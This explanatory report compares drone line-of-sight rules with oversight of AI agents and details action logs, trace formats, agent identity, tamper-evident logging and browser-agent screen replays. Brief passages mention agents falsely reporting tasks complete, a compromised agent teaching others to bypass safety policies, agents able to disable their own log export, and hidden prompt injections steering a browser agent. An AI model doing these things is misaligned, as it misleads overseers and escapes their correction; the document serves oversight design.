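# What overseers of AI agents need to be able to see

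## What line-of-sight rules ask of an overseer, and what that means for software

A software agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with little help by taking actions in software, such as clicking through a website, editing files or sending requests to another program. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting what the agent does wrong. This requires perceptual access, the ability to find out what the agent is doing, and with what effect, in time to act on it. Researchers and developers are still working out what perceptual access to software should consist of. Aviation regulators faced a related problem with small drones, whose pilots stand on the ground, and wrote a short, concrete answer into law.

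### Watching a drone

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil drones under 55 pounds through *Part 107* (2016). Section 107.31 (14 CFR 107.31) requires that the pilot be able to see the aircraft throughout the flight with no device other than glasses or contact lenses, which rules out relying on binoculars or the drone's own camera. The pilot must be able to use that view to know the aircraft's location; determine its attitude (its tilt in the air), altitude and direction of flight; observe the airspace for other traffic or hazards; and determine that the aircraft does not endanger anyone's life or property.

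The list of purposes makes the rule stricter than it sounds. A pilot who can see the drone as a speck over the trees but cannot tell which way it is heading does not comply.

A pilot may bring in a visual observer, a second person who helps to spot other aircraft and obstacles. Section 107.31 requires everyone involved to be able to see the drone, but either the observer or the people flying it can do the actual watching, so a pilot may look down at the controls while the observer looks up. Under Section 107.33, the pilot and observer must stay in effective communication at all times, and together they must scan the airspace and keep track of the drone's position "through direct visual observation". An observer would add nothing by relying on the pilot's description of where the drone was, and very little if they saw a helicopter coming but could not reach the pilot.

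Other sections of the rules connect watching the drone with controlling it. The pilot is directly responsible for the operation, has final authority over it, and must be able to direct the aircraft. Nobody may fly or observe more than one drone at a time, or fly when visibility from the control station is under three miles.

Even so, the FAA has found that pilots misjudge what they can see. *There's More to VLOS Than Meets the Eye* (VLOS is visual line of sight), an FAA publication, reports at least 17 confirmed or probable collisions between drones and crewed aircraft since 2017. None of the drone pilots had complied with the line-of-sight rules, though some thought they had. Investigators of collisions and near misses found that pilots either were not watching the airspace or had overestimated their ability to see and avoid a low-flying aircraft. The pilots' mistaken confidence is more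 informative than the number of collisions or the finding that pilots failed to watch the airspace. That finding is partly circular, since a pilot who doesn't notice a helicopter in time has more or less by definition failed to observe the airspace, and a count of collisions doesn't show how often compliant flights go wrong.

The FAA advises drone pilots to fly where they can see to the horizon for at least half a mile in every direction. It bases this distance on reaction time, citing a US Navy study in which an undistracted pilot took 12.5 seconds on average to react to another aircraft. A helicopter at 115 miles per hour covers about 0.4 miles in that time, which the agency rounds up to half a mile. In general, the necessary viewing distance is the speed of the approaching hazard multiplied by the time the watcher needs to respond. Even a perfect view of the drone does not help if a hill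 hides the helicopter until it is five seconds away.

### Replacing sight with instruments

Requiring line of sight excludes most delivery routes and long inspections. Operators can apply for a waiver. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports in *Transforming Aviation* (2026) that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight by December 2025. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would make such flights routine (FAA, 2025).

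The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (May 2025) had set out the agency's reasoning. It said existing regulations were not written for technologies that could "at a minimum, replace the human eye". Part 108 would shift some responsibility for safety from humans to systems and from individual pilots to organizations, and the safety of these flights would depend on accurate flight data. Under the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (beyond visual line of sight), an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The operator would record each flight's time, path, altitudes, purpose and assigned staff, among other details, and would report events such as a loss of control or the failure of a data service.

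The main instrument is ADS-B, a radio system in which an aircraft broadcasts its GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second, while radar updates every 5 to 12 seconds. A drone operator with a receiver can track a distant plane better than anyone could by eye, as long as the plane is broadcasting. According to GAO, many gliders, balloons, crop dusters and helicopters do not have to carry the equipment, and some government flights may switch it off. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, but most of the approved waivers rely on ADS-B. General aviation groups told GAO that combining ADS-B with one of the other sensors would be safest.

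One of the main disputes over the proposal is how widely to require that second sensor. The requirement to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting would apply only in the busy airspace around larger airports and over the most densely populated areas. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Matt Pearl and Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, object that population density predicts how much damage a falling drone would do but is a poor guide to whether a drone will meet another aircraft. Some drone manufacturers say even the limited requirement is technically unrealistic, and would rather have more crewed aircraft broadcast.

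The FAA reopened the proposal for comment in January 2026 with *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) and asked, among other things, whether any of the newer broadcasting devices can alert the user to a malfunction. A pilot who loses sight of a drone usually knows it at once, but when an aircraft's transmitter fails, a coordinator who depends on it sees the same empty display as when there is no traffic.

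In comments summarized by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry groups also warned that the proposal's simplified interfaces would effectively end traditional piloting, because coordinators would issue high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the drone.

None of this is law yet. The FAA sent a final version of the rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, on July 10, 2026. Its contents were not public then (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), and they may differ from the proposal. The rule was still under review on December 3, four days before Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

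### Four questions about an agent

An overseer of software is in roughly the same position as the flight coordinator, with a goal stated in general terms and a machine they can't see. Knowing how an agent acts helps to identify what an overseer can observe.

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the program that carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. The harness first gives the model a list of available tools and the inputs each one takes. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete outdated invoices from a shared folder. The model writes a tool call to list the folder's contents. A tool call is a request for one action, with its arguments (here, the folder's address), in a format the harness can parse. The harness runs the listing and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model might then call a tool to open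 a file, check the file's date, and call another tool to delete it. The loop continues until the model writes a message with no tool call. At any turn, the harness can refuse a call or hold it until a person approves.

The request in this example leaves a lot open, including whether "outdated" means older than a year or already paid. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a paper about the minutes people spend waiting for agents, reviews research showing that users tend to compress what they want into a brief prompt, and that the gap between their intention and the agent's interpretation widens as tasks get more complex. In studies of charts made by language models, the models made consequential design choices that users had not specified and did not notice. So the overseer has to look for reasonable-seeming decisions that nobody asked for, as well as for malfunctions.

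The four functions in the drone rule carry over to software as four questions.

1. **What is it acting on?** This corresponds to the drone's location. For the invoice agent the answer includes the folder, the account it has logged in with, and whether the files are the originals or a test copy. A correct command in the wrong place can be the whole error.
2. **What state is it in, and what will it do next?** A pilot reads attitude, altitude and direction in order to judge where the drone will be in a few seconds. The equivalents for an agent are the step it has reached, the results it has received so far, any failures it is retrying, and its plan.
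3. **What else is changing around it?** A colleague may be adding invoices to the same folder while the agent works, and a web page may change between the agent's reading it and acting on it. Other agents count as traffic too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a documented case in which one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety policies.
4. **Is it about to cause harm?** The answer depends on the other three and on some knowledge of consequences, such as whether the folder has a backup, or whether a tax authority still requires the files.

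The third question is probably the easiest to neglect. A record of the agent's tool calls contains what the agent did and what came back. Like the glider with no transmitter, the colleague's new invoices are missing from that record unless the agent happens to list the folder again.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A pilot can see a drone directly, even when its software is malfunctioning. An overseer can see an agent's work only through records that programs produce, and someone decided what each program would include. These records differ in how much they depend on the agent. A database's own list of deletions doesn't depend on the model's account of events. The model doesn't write the harness's log of tool calls either, though that log covers only what passed through the harness. The agent's closing message, its self-report, is written by the same model whose work the overseer is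 checking.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that having a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person "can independently see into the loop". It criticizes current designs for letting agents present their own processing on their own terms. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites deployed agents that reported a task as complete when the state of the underlying system contradicted the report. An overseer reading only those reports would have been like a visual observer who takes the pilot's word for the drone's position.

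Sight is also continuous, while records of agents have gaps. ADS-B and radar take readings at regular intervals, so the longest gap is known in advance. An action log instead adds an entry when the agent calls a tool. One line may record a call that renames a single file, and the next a call that starts a script that changes ten thousand. Screenshots taken after each click miss a warning that appears and disappears between clicks.

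Because a drone has momentum, a pilot can tell a good deal about where it can be in two seconds from its current position and heading. An agent has no such constraint. After forty harmless file listings, its next call can be a deletion if the harness permits deletions. The agent's tools and permissions limit what it can do next, and an overseer can't learn what they are just by watching its past actions. To judge what the agent could do next, the overseer needs the list of permissions as well as the history. The agent also doesn't stay in one place, since a single task can touch an inbox, a payment system and a code repository within seconds.

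Timing also differs, and here software has an advantage. A drone pilot's margin is the distance to the hazard divided by its speed, minus reaction time. For an overseer of software, the margin is the time between evidence appearing and the effect becoming irreversible, again minus reaction time. If the log entry arrives after a permanent deletion, the margin is negative and the log can only help explain the loss. But a harness can hold the deletion until someone answers, whereas a drone pilot cannot pause an approaching helicopter. Software can also keep backups, and stored records let an overseer review a run as often as necessary. Some errors that would be fatal in the air are therefore recoverable in software, though an email sent to a customer cannot be taken back.

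### Situation awareness, and how to count what an overseer catches

The pilot and the overseer are both trying to maintain what human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, calls situation awareness. In the standard definition, which Mica Endsley set out in 1995, it has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. With the invoice agent, perception is noticing a deletion command in the log, comprehension is realizing that the folder in the command holds the only copy, and projection is foreseeing that the agent will do the same to the next folder.

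The levels explain why a complete record may not be enough for an overseer, since a log may supply everything needed for perception without helping with the other two levels. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says that supervising an agent takes situation awareness, the authority to intervene, enough time to do so, and a usable mental model of the system's current state, likely next actions and limits of competence. This is close to what Part 107 requires of a pilot, except that Part 107 does not include the limits of competence. An agent's overseer needs to know those limits to recognize when the system has exceeded them, which is harder when its behaviour changes over time or it produces a very wide range of outputs.

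Showing people more does not always help. The same paper reviews research in which transparency, meaning displays that show what a system is doing and why, tended to improve situation awareness and performance. But attempts to validate models of transparency remain inconclusive, and some displays added mental load or had inconsistent effects across tasks. More automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but it also reduces situation awareness and makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. Separately, attention fades during long watches. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, governance frameworks specify what overseers must be able to do, such as interpreting outputs and approving actions, but contain little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision point.

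Researchers can measure whether overseers can spot errors. They usually take a set of agent runs with known errors, give the runs to people or to an automated monitor (a program that reads records and flags suspected errors), and count the flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain an error, and an overseer flags 16 of those 20, along with 49 of the 980 error-free runs.

| Measure | Calculation | In this example |
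|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | faulty runs flagged ÷ all faulty runs | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| Miss rate | faulty runs not flagged ÷ all faulty runs | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |
| False alarm rate | correct runs flagged ÷ all correct runs | 49 ÷ 980 = 5% |
| Precision | faulty runs flagged ÷ all runs flagged | 16 ÷ 65 ≈ 25% |

A hit rate means little without a false alarm rate, because an overseer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Precision is the figure that most directly affects the people who receive the flags. In this example, the overseer seldom flags a correct run, but three out of four flags are wrong because faulty runs are rare. If half of the 1,000 runs were faulty, the same hit rate and false alarm rate would produce 400 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 94%. Experiments often include a much higher share of faulty runs than ordinary work does, so an overseer's precision can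 look much better in an experiment than it would be on the job.

The unit of counting also matters. A monitor with a false alarm rate of only 1% per tool call has an 87% chance of interrupting a run of 200 calls at least once for no reason, if the false alarms are independent. None of the four measures includes time. A flag raised an hour after the agent has emptied the folder counts as a hit in the table, so a study of oversight during a run also has to report when each flag was raised.

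## What an action log records when an agent calls a tool

The basic record of an agent's work is its action log, the list of tool calls and results that the harness or the target system keeps.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early plan for identifying agents, monitoring them and logging their activity. Agent identifiers would tell a bank or website that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring would flag or block problem behaviour. Activity logs would store selected inputs and outputs so that investigators could later connect a harm to an agent and its user. A monitor can stop a forbidden action without storing anything, so monitoring does not require logging. Chan and colleagues did not recommend immediate adoption, because they thought feasibility and the effects on privacy needed more research.

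A log's usefulness depends on who keeps it. The company running the agent is better placed to record how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the tool's provider to record what the tool did.

### Four places to record one call

Suppose an online shop's customer service agent is handling a complaint about a broken lamp, and the model writes a tool call to refund $40. The call names the refund tool and gives the order number and the amount as arguments. The call first goes to the agent framework, the code library the shop's developers used to build the agent. The framework adds the model's message to the stored conversation and passes the call to the harness. The harness checks the call against the shop's permission rules, attaches the shop's credential for the payment service and sends a request over the network. Many companies route such requests through a gateway, a server that can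 inspect, limit or block traffic. The payment service verifies the credential, checks the arguments, writes the refund to its ledger and returns a response to the model along the same path.

| Place | What it can record | What it leaves out | Who could alter it or switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The model's messages, the calls it requested, handoffs to other agents | How the harness carried out the call | The agent's developers, and the agent if it can write to the log files |
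| Harness | The call as sent, the permission decision, the duration, the result or error | Effects that the response doesn't mention | Whoever controls the harness's settings, and the agent if it can edit them |
| Network gateway | Requests and responses that pass through it | Local actions, such as file edits, and traffic that takes another route | The company's network administrators |
| Target system's audit log | The operation, the account that requested it, the resulting change | The agent's task and reasons, and often whether an agent was involved at all | The target system's administrators |

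The framework and the harness are often the same program. When they are separate, developers need to know which one keeps the log. Anthropic's library for building agents runs the company's coding agent, Claude Code, as a separate process. Claude Code, not the library, produces all the log data.

A gateway is attractive because one installation covers many agents. But Wang (2026) acknowledges in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway cannot record a whole run, because planning, document retrieval and local tool work may not pass through it. This is more credible because Wang was writing for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway.

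The payment service's ledger is the best evidence of whether the customer got the money, but it is also the record with the least information about the agent. To connect the ledger to the agent's task, an overseer needs an identifier that appears in both the ledger and the action log.

### The fields of a useful entry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of attributes. Each span can also carry the ID of a parent span, so the spans of a run form a tree. OpenTelemetry calls this tree a trace, though people also use that word for everything an overseer can see about a run.

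Two sets of OpenTelemetry conventions apply to agents. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span for the work of one agent and an `invoke_workflow` span for a process that coordinates several. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds a span for each request to a model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The table compares the fields an overseer would want for the refund with those the conventions provide.

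| Field | In the refund example | In OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start 10:02:00, end 10:02:10 | Part of every span |
| Agent identity | Customer service agent, instance 7 | ID, name and version on the agent's span, where available |
| User identity | Customer 20418 | No attribute on the tool span |
| Tool | `refund_order` | Recommended |
| Arguments | Order 1187, $40 | Opt-in |
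| Result | Error: timeout | Error type required on failure; contents of a successful result opt-in |
| Authorization | Shop rule: refunds under $50 need no approval | No attribute |
| Parent task | Support ticket 5532 | ID of the parent span |

By default, software that follows the conventions does not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are often sensitive and large. An overseer reading a default log might learn that the agent called the refund tool at 10:02, but not how much it refunded or to whom.

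Switching on the details may still leave gaps. Claude Code also withholds tool arguments by default. When an administrator turns them on, according to Anthropic, the general argument field cuts any value longer than 512 characters and limits the whole to about 4,000. If an agent sends a long database command through a tool, the condition that restricts which rows to delete could come after the cut. (Shell commands have a separate field, which Claude Code does not shorten.)

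The software company TinyFish argues in an essay that the conventions are written for someone looking for bugs. They identify the software that ran but have no field for who authorized the agent to act or whether a person approved a particular call. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, recommends logging approval status from the first day, along with retries and a flag for calls that have side effects. Harness developers can add such fields themselves. Claude Code records whether each permission decision came from a configuration setting, a hook (a script that runs automatically at certain points) or the user. When a user rejects a call, Claude Code logs the decision but no result, because the tool never ran. Someone who searches only the results will miss everything the agent tried to do but was not allowed to.

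The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI fields in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. One change replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a saved search for the old name would miss new entries. OpenTelemetry moved the AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026. Wang reports that they still had "Development" status and no official release on August 21.

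### Nested spans for subagents

An agent can delegate part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide for developers, includes the record of a real run in which a root agent did this twice. Simplified, the tree looks like this:

```
Root agent (97 seconds)
├── 6 model responses
├── 2 calls to start subagents
├── Subagent A (24 seconds)
│   ├── 2 model responses
│   └── 1 command
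├── Subagent B (21 seconds)
│   ├── 3 model responses
│   ├── 2 document fetches
│   └── 1 call to send input
├── 1 call to a test tool
└── 3 calls to wait for subagents
```

In a flat list, the command would be one of ten tool calls, five of which only started the subagents or waited for them. The tree shows which agent ran the command, and the overseer can open that agent's span to read its instructions, if the software recorded them. This is useful when the root agent received sound instructions but passed on a garbled version to the subagent.

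OpenAI builds these trees only after a turn ends, and the agent's answer can appear before they are ready, so overseers can use them only to review the turn afterwards. An overseer who wants to step in during the 97 seconds has to use a separate stream of live events.

A tree can also extend beyond one company's software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its specification of July 28, 2026 fixed the names of the fields that carry a tree's ID with each request, AAIF reports. If the shop's agent reached the payment service through MCP, the service could attach its spans to the shop's tree, and the tree's ID would serve as the shared identifier that the ledger lacks. Both companies would have to record spans and agree to share them.

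### The run as a sequence of steps

Researchers who compare agents need a format that doesn't depend on any one framework. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, encountered one framework that logs a tree of operations and another that logs a flat list of messages. They converted both into a trajectory, an ordered sequence of *n* steps:

*T* = ⟨*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ⟩, where *s*ᵢ = (*o*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ)

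In step *i*, the observation *o*ᵢ is what the agent received from its environment, such as the contents of a web page or an error message from its last action. The reasoning *r*ᵢ is the text in which the model assesses the situation and plans. The action *a*ᵢ is what it then does, and *u*ᵢ is the address (URL) where it does it. For an API call, *u*ᵢ can be the address of the service that receives the request.

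No element of *s*ᵢ represents the actual state of the target system, so the trajectory records the effect of *a*ᵢ only if a later observation includes it.

Most of a trajectory is also irrelevant to checking the answer. Zhang and colleagues went through 96 web tasks by hand and marked the steps a person would need to verify the agent's result. The agents took an average of 12.26 steps per task, of which 3.09, or about 25%, were needed. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages and failed attempts. The share may well differ for agents that use APIs, which don't scroll, but a complete log will probably still contain many steps the reader has to skip.

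### A log that shows $40 and a ledger that shows $80

Suppose the payment service is slow on the day of the refund, and the harness stops waiting for a response after ten seconds.

| Time | Harness log | Payment ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | Request: refund $40 on order 1187 | |
| 10:02:04 | | Refund R-501, $40 |
| 10:02:10 | Error: timeout | |
| 10:02:12 | Request: refund $40 on order 1187 | |
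| 10:02:13 | Success: refund R-502, $40 | Refund R-502, $40 |

The harness log shows one failure and one success, which looks like a single $40 refund. The ledger shows two refunds, totaling $80. Neither record contains a false entry. A timeout means only that no response arrived in time, but the model misread it as a failed refund, and an overseer could easily do the same. The trajectory contains the timeout in one observation and the success in the next, but R-501 does not appear in it.

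*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls APIs the most legible way for an agent to act, because each call names an operation and its arguments, and the service can check and record them. This is true of the request, but the effect of an API call is harder to check than the effect of a click, because there is no screen to compare with the log. After a click, for example, a screenshot can show that a shopping cart holds two items when the log lists three. An API response contains only the fields that the service's developers chose to return, so checking the effect takes a second query.

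That second query, known as a read-back, would have solved the problem here. After the timeout, the harness or the agent queries the payment service for all refunds on order 1187. If the list includes R-501, there is no reason to retry. An empty list is less conclusive, since the first request may still be in progress. An overseer can run the same query after the task to find duplicates that the harness log does not show.

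An idempotency key, a unique label that the harness attaches to a request, prevents the duplicate. The payment service stores the key with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome without paying again. With a key, the second call in the example would have returned R-501, and the ledger would have stayed at $40.

This works only if the service supports such keys and both attempts carry the same one. The retry in the example is a new tool call with a new call ID, so if the harness generated a new key for every call, the shop would still pay the refund twice. The harness could instead build the key from the ticket and order numbers, but that might block a second refund that the shop owes.

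Some retries never reach the log. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's requests to the model fail, it retries internally and logs a single error event only after the final attempt fails. Those retries are mostly harmless because they only request text from the model. If a payment library worked the same way, the harness log could show a single successful refund when retries had sent the customer $80 in total.

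### What happens inside a script

The refund log contains one entry for each attempt, but when an agent runs a script, one entry can cover thousands of operations. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that shell commands and API calls are often easier to audit than mouse clicks but usually carry more authority, so each mistake can do more damage.

Suppose the shop's agent writes a script called `clean_up_orders.py` and runs it. The harness can log the command, how long it took and whether it ended in an error. None of this shows which orders the script changed. Opening the file later may not help either, because the agent may have edited it since the run. An overseer needs a copy of the script as it was when it ran, plus the database's record of the changes.

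When its tracing feature is on, Claude Code passes the ID of the current span to each shell command it starts, so a program that produces spans can attach them to the right place in the tree. This helps with programs that developers have already set up to produce spans. A script that the agent has just written will probably produce none unless someone told the agent to include them.

### Whose name is on the action

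Claude Code has no separate account for sessions that developers start. Anthropic's documentation explains that Claude Code's log attributes the agent's commands and file edits to the developer. If the agent uses a developer's credentials to delete a database table, the database will also log the deletion under the developer's name, and the entry won't show whether the agent or the developer issued the command.

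When an application serves many customers, its log entries carry only the application's own credential unless its developers add each customer's identity. Without that identity, an overseer can't tell whose request led to a given action, such as a refund.

Adding the agent's name to the log does not settle who is responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, imagines investigators of an unauthorized network access who find in the logs that the agent identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent" and gave a build number. They still do not know which person or company sent it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a version number as a partial identifier, since two agents from the same release can share it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends IDs that distinguish individual instances, so that investigators can separate the actions of otherwise identical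 agents.

These papers extend the identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) added that an ID could link subagents to the agent that created them, which would help if an agent split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. It also warned that attackers could steal IDs. Late that year, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

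Companies have since built parts of them into products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors, describes identity services that Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud offer for agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that websites can verify that the requests come from the agent. The signature alone does not show what the user authorized. On-behalf-of delegation addresses this with a credential that identifies the agent as an agent and proves what it is allowed to do for the user. With this credential, the payment service could log both the shop's agent and the customer it was serving.

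The difficulty grows with each handoff, because a subagent's credential has to preserve the original user's identity and limits. *AI Identity* (April 2026) found no technical standard that covers delegation from beginning to end.

### Tampering, missing entries and privacy

A log is weak evidence if the agent can change it. Anthropic's documentation warns that a setting in a code repository can turn off Claude Code's log export unless an administrator or the developer who starts the program has already set it. Because coding agents edit files in the repository, a company that relies on the log should have an administrator lock the setting and should send entries to a server where the agent has no permission to edit or delete them.

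Operators can make later changes to a log detectable by chaining its entries. The logging program adds a hash to each entry, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recompute every hash after it, and the result will not match a copy of the latest hash that the operator keeps elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an IBM framework, AGENTSAFE, that ties every action to a similar cryptographic chain, and calls the resulting logs tamper-proof. "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate, because the chain exposes changes but does not prevent them. The chain also cannot reveal a call that the harness never logged.

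Entries can go missing without any tampering. If the server that collects Claude Code's logs is unreachable, the agent keeps working and by default discards the data without reporting an error to the application. If something kills the process, its unsent entries are lost too. An overseer who sees no entries then can't tell whether the agent did nothing or the log failed. Claude Code numbers its events in order, so a gap in the numbers would reveal a loss in the middle of a run, but not at the end.

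Apart from any legal duty, how long to keep a log depends on how long errors take to surface. If the shop deletes its harness log after 30 days and an accountant finds the double refund after 60, the ledger will show that the shop paid twice but not why. Chan and colleagues expected some harms to appear only after the agent responsible had stopped running. Investigators might also have to combine the logs of several agents if one continued another's work.

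Long retention and full detail both reduce privacy. When an agent handles someone's email, purchases and medical appointments, its log amounts to a record of that person's life, and Chan and colleagues worried that governments or the companies running agents could use such logs for surveillance. They suggested giving each reader the least detail their purpose requires. For example, a regulator studying trends might receive only totals, while an investigator would have to justify a request for one user's records. The logs are also a target for attackers, since they can contain everything the agent read. OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data store the contents separately and put only a reference in the span, so an engineer who needs timings does not automatically get customers' messages.

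AAIF recommends storing only metadata at first and capturing full contents for a sample of runs, for failures and for debugging. This saves storage and limits exposure, but it will usually miss the full contents of a run in which an agent refunds the wrong customer without triggering an error. The side-effect flag that AAIF also recommends is probably a better criterion for choosing what to capture. The shop could keep the arguments and results of every call that moves money, sends a message or deletes data, and discard the contents of ordinary searches much sooner.

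## Live views and screen replays of browser agents

When an agent works through a web browser, its action log may record little more than a click 412 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 310 from the top. The overseer has to see the page to find out what the agent clicked on. A live view shows the agent's browser while it works, and a screen replay shows stored images or page states after the run.

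### What the agent receives and what the overseer sees

A browser agent can receive a page in several forms. A screenshot is an image of the part of the page that fits in the window. The page's code also contains the text and buttons further down, along with anything the page hides. The browser uses this code to build an accessibility tree, an outline meant for screen readers that lists each button, link and field with its name and state. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a set of test tasks in healthcare administration, gives agents either a screenshot or a list of elements derived from the accessibility tree. An agent given the list can choose a button by name, while an agent given the screenshot has to work out where the button is.

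Screenshots work with almost any program and show what a person would see. But *Tactile* (2026), a paper on how agents operate computers, points out that an image does not directly show what a click will do. It also lists reasons a step can fail, including an outdated screenshot, an ambiguous target, a miscalculated position and a program that did not respond. These failures can look much the same in a replay.

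The overseer usually sees the page as a person would, even if the agent is reading its code. Attackers can exploit this difference by hiding instructions in the page, a form of prompt injection. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, such instructions may be invisible to the user but visible to the agent. If hidden instructions told the agent to search the user's email, a replay made of images would show the search but not the reason for it.

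The agent may also have access to less of the session than the overseer does. The agents in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) keep their five most recent screenshots and a text history of the session. At about five seconds per step, the agent loses each screenshot after roughly 25 seconds. An overseer can scroll back to a price on the first page, while the agent may have only its own note of the price.

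### Four ways to capture a page

The table compares the main methods for a ten-minute run. The storage figures are illustrative, calculated from an assumed 300 kilobytes per screenshot and one megabit per second of video.

| Method | What it preserves | Storage | What the overseer can inspect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live view | Nothing, unless someone records it | None | Nothing |
| Screenshot every 5 seconds | The visible area at 120 moments | 36 MB | The images, but not the page behind them |
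| Video | The visible area throughout, including brief messages | 75 MB | Any moment, but no hidden text or off-screen content |
| Page-state recording | The page's code at the start and each later change | Often less than video, but more for large or busy pages | Text, link addresses and content further down the page |

A program makes a page-state recording by copying the page's structure and then storing each change with its time. A player uses this data to rebuild the page as it was at any moment. The overseer can search the rebuilt page, scroll down it and check where a link led, which makes this the most useful format for investigating an error. HANSEL, the verification tool that Zhang and colleagues built, also gives users reconstructed pages.

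But the rebuilt page can differ from the original. Recorders often cannot capture video or graphics drawn by the page's own code, and any images they did not copy may have since changed on the website. A page-state recording can also store more private information than a screenshot, because it includes parts of the page nobody looked at.

### An inbox before and an inbox after

Suppose an agent acts every 2 seconds and the recorder takes a screenshot every 5 seconds. The agent then takes an average of 2.5 actions per screenshot, so at least 60% of its actions have no screenshot of their own.

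If a browser agent acts every two seconds, starting at 1.5 seconds, a recorder that takes frames at 5 and 10 seconds can miss an entire task. At 5.5 seconds the agent opens a draft email, at 7.5 it clicks "Send", and at 9.5 it returns to the inbox. Both frames show the inbox, so an overseer who saw only these frames could reasonably conclude that the agent had been idle.

If something stays on screen for *d* seconds and the recorder takes a frame every *c* seconds, the chance of capturing it is *d* ÷ *c*, up to a maximum of 1. A recorder that takes a frame every 5 seconds has a 60% chance of capturing a confirmation message that disappears after 3 seconds. It would have to take a frame at least every 3 seconds to be sure of capturing the message.

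Taking a screenshot after every action gets rid of the 2.5-to-1 problem at any speed, and most browser agents already view the screen this way. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) puts the usual interval between an agent's screenshots at 3 to 5 seconds. The agent misses anything that appears and disappears within that interval, as well as all sound. In one of the paper's test tasks, a web page rotates through five customer reviews, and each screenshot can show at most one.

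Li and Shi address this by sampling the screen about three times a second and discarding a sample if fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed. They also transcribe speech and have the model write short descriptions of what it sees. On 100 tasks with moving or spoken content, these changes raised agents' success rates by up to 48 percentage points. One newer model did worse with the extra images, but a recorder can keep them for the overseer without passing them to the agent.

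The 1% rule would need adjusting for that purpose. On a screen of 1,280 by 720 pixels, 1% is 9,216 pixels, the area of a square 96 pixels wide. The number on a shopping cart icon is far smaller, so a change from 1 to 4 would not trigger a capture. Li and Shi's system also takes a screenshot after each action, which would show the new number if it stayed on screen.

### Loading pages, long pages and other tabs

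A screenshot taken too soon after a click may show the old page or half of the new one. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks, pause for 0 to 10 seconds after an action. A long pause lets the page load but may miss brief messages. Waiting until the image stops changing can also fail, because a page can pause partway through loading. Su and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether a screen has settled. They use it to decide when the agent should look, and a recorder could use the same signal to time its screenshots.

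There is also a delay between the agent's screenshot and its action. Su and colleagues cite an average of 6.51 seconds on OSWorld. If a dialog box opens during that delay, the agent's click may land on it. A replay containing only the screenshots the agent received would show the click on the earlier page, where it would look sensible. The recorder therefore also needs to capture a frame immediately before the click.

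Screenshots and video don't show content below the visible area. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) prepared a screenshot-only version of an insurance test, and 18 of 144 page checks failed because the content did not fit in the window. A separate check could not read 4 of 404 values from the images. They cancelled that version before running any agents on it.

Recordings can also leave out whole tabs. ChatGPT agent, a browser agent OpenAI has since withdrawn, took screenshots only of the window where the task was active, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. A half-finished payment form in a second tab would have appeared in the replay only when the agent switched to that tab.

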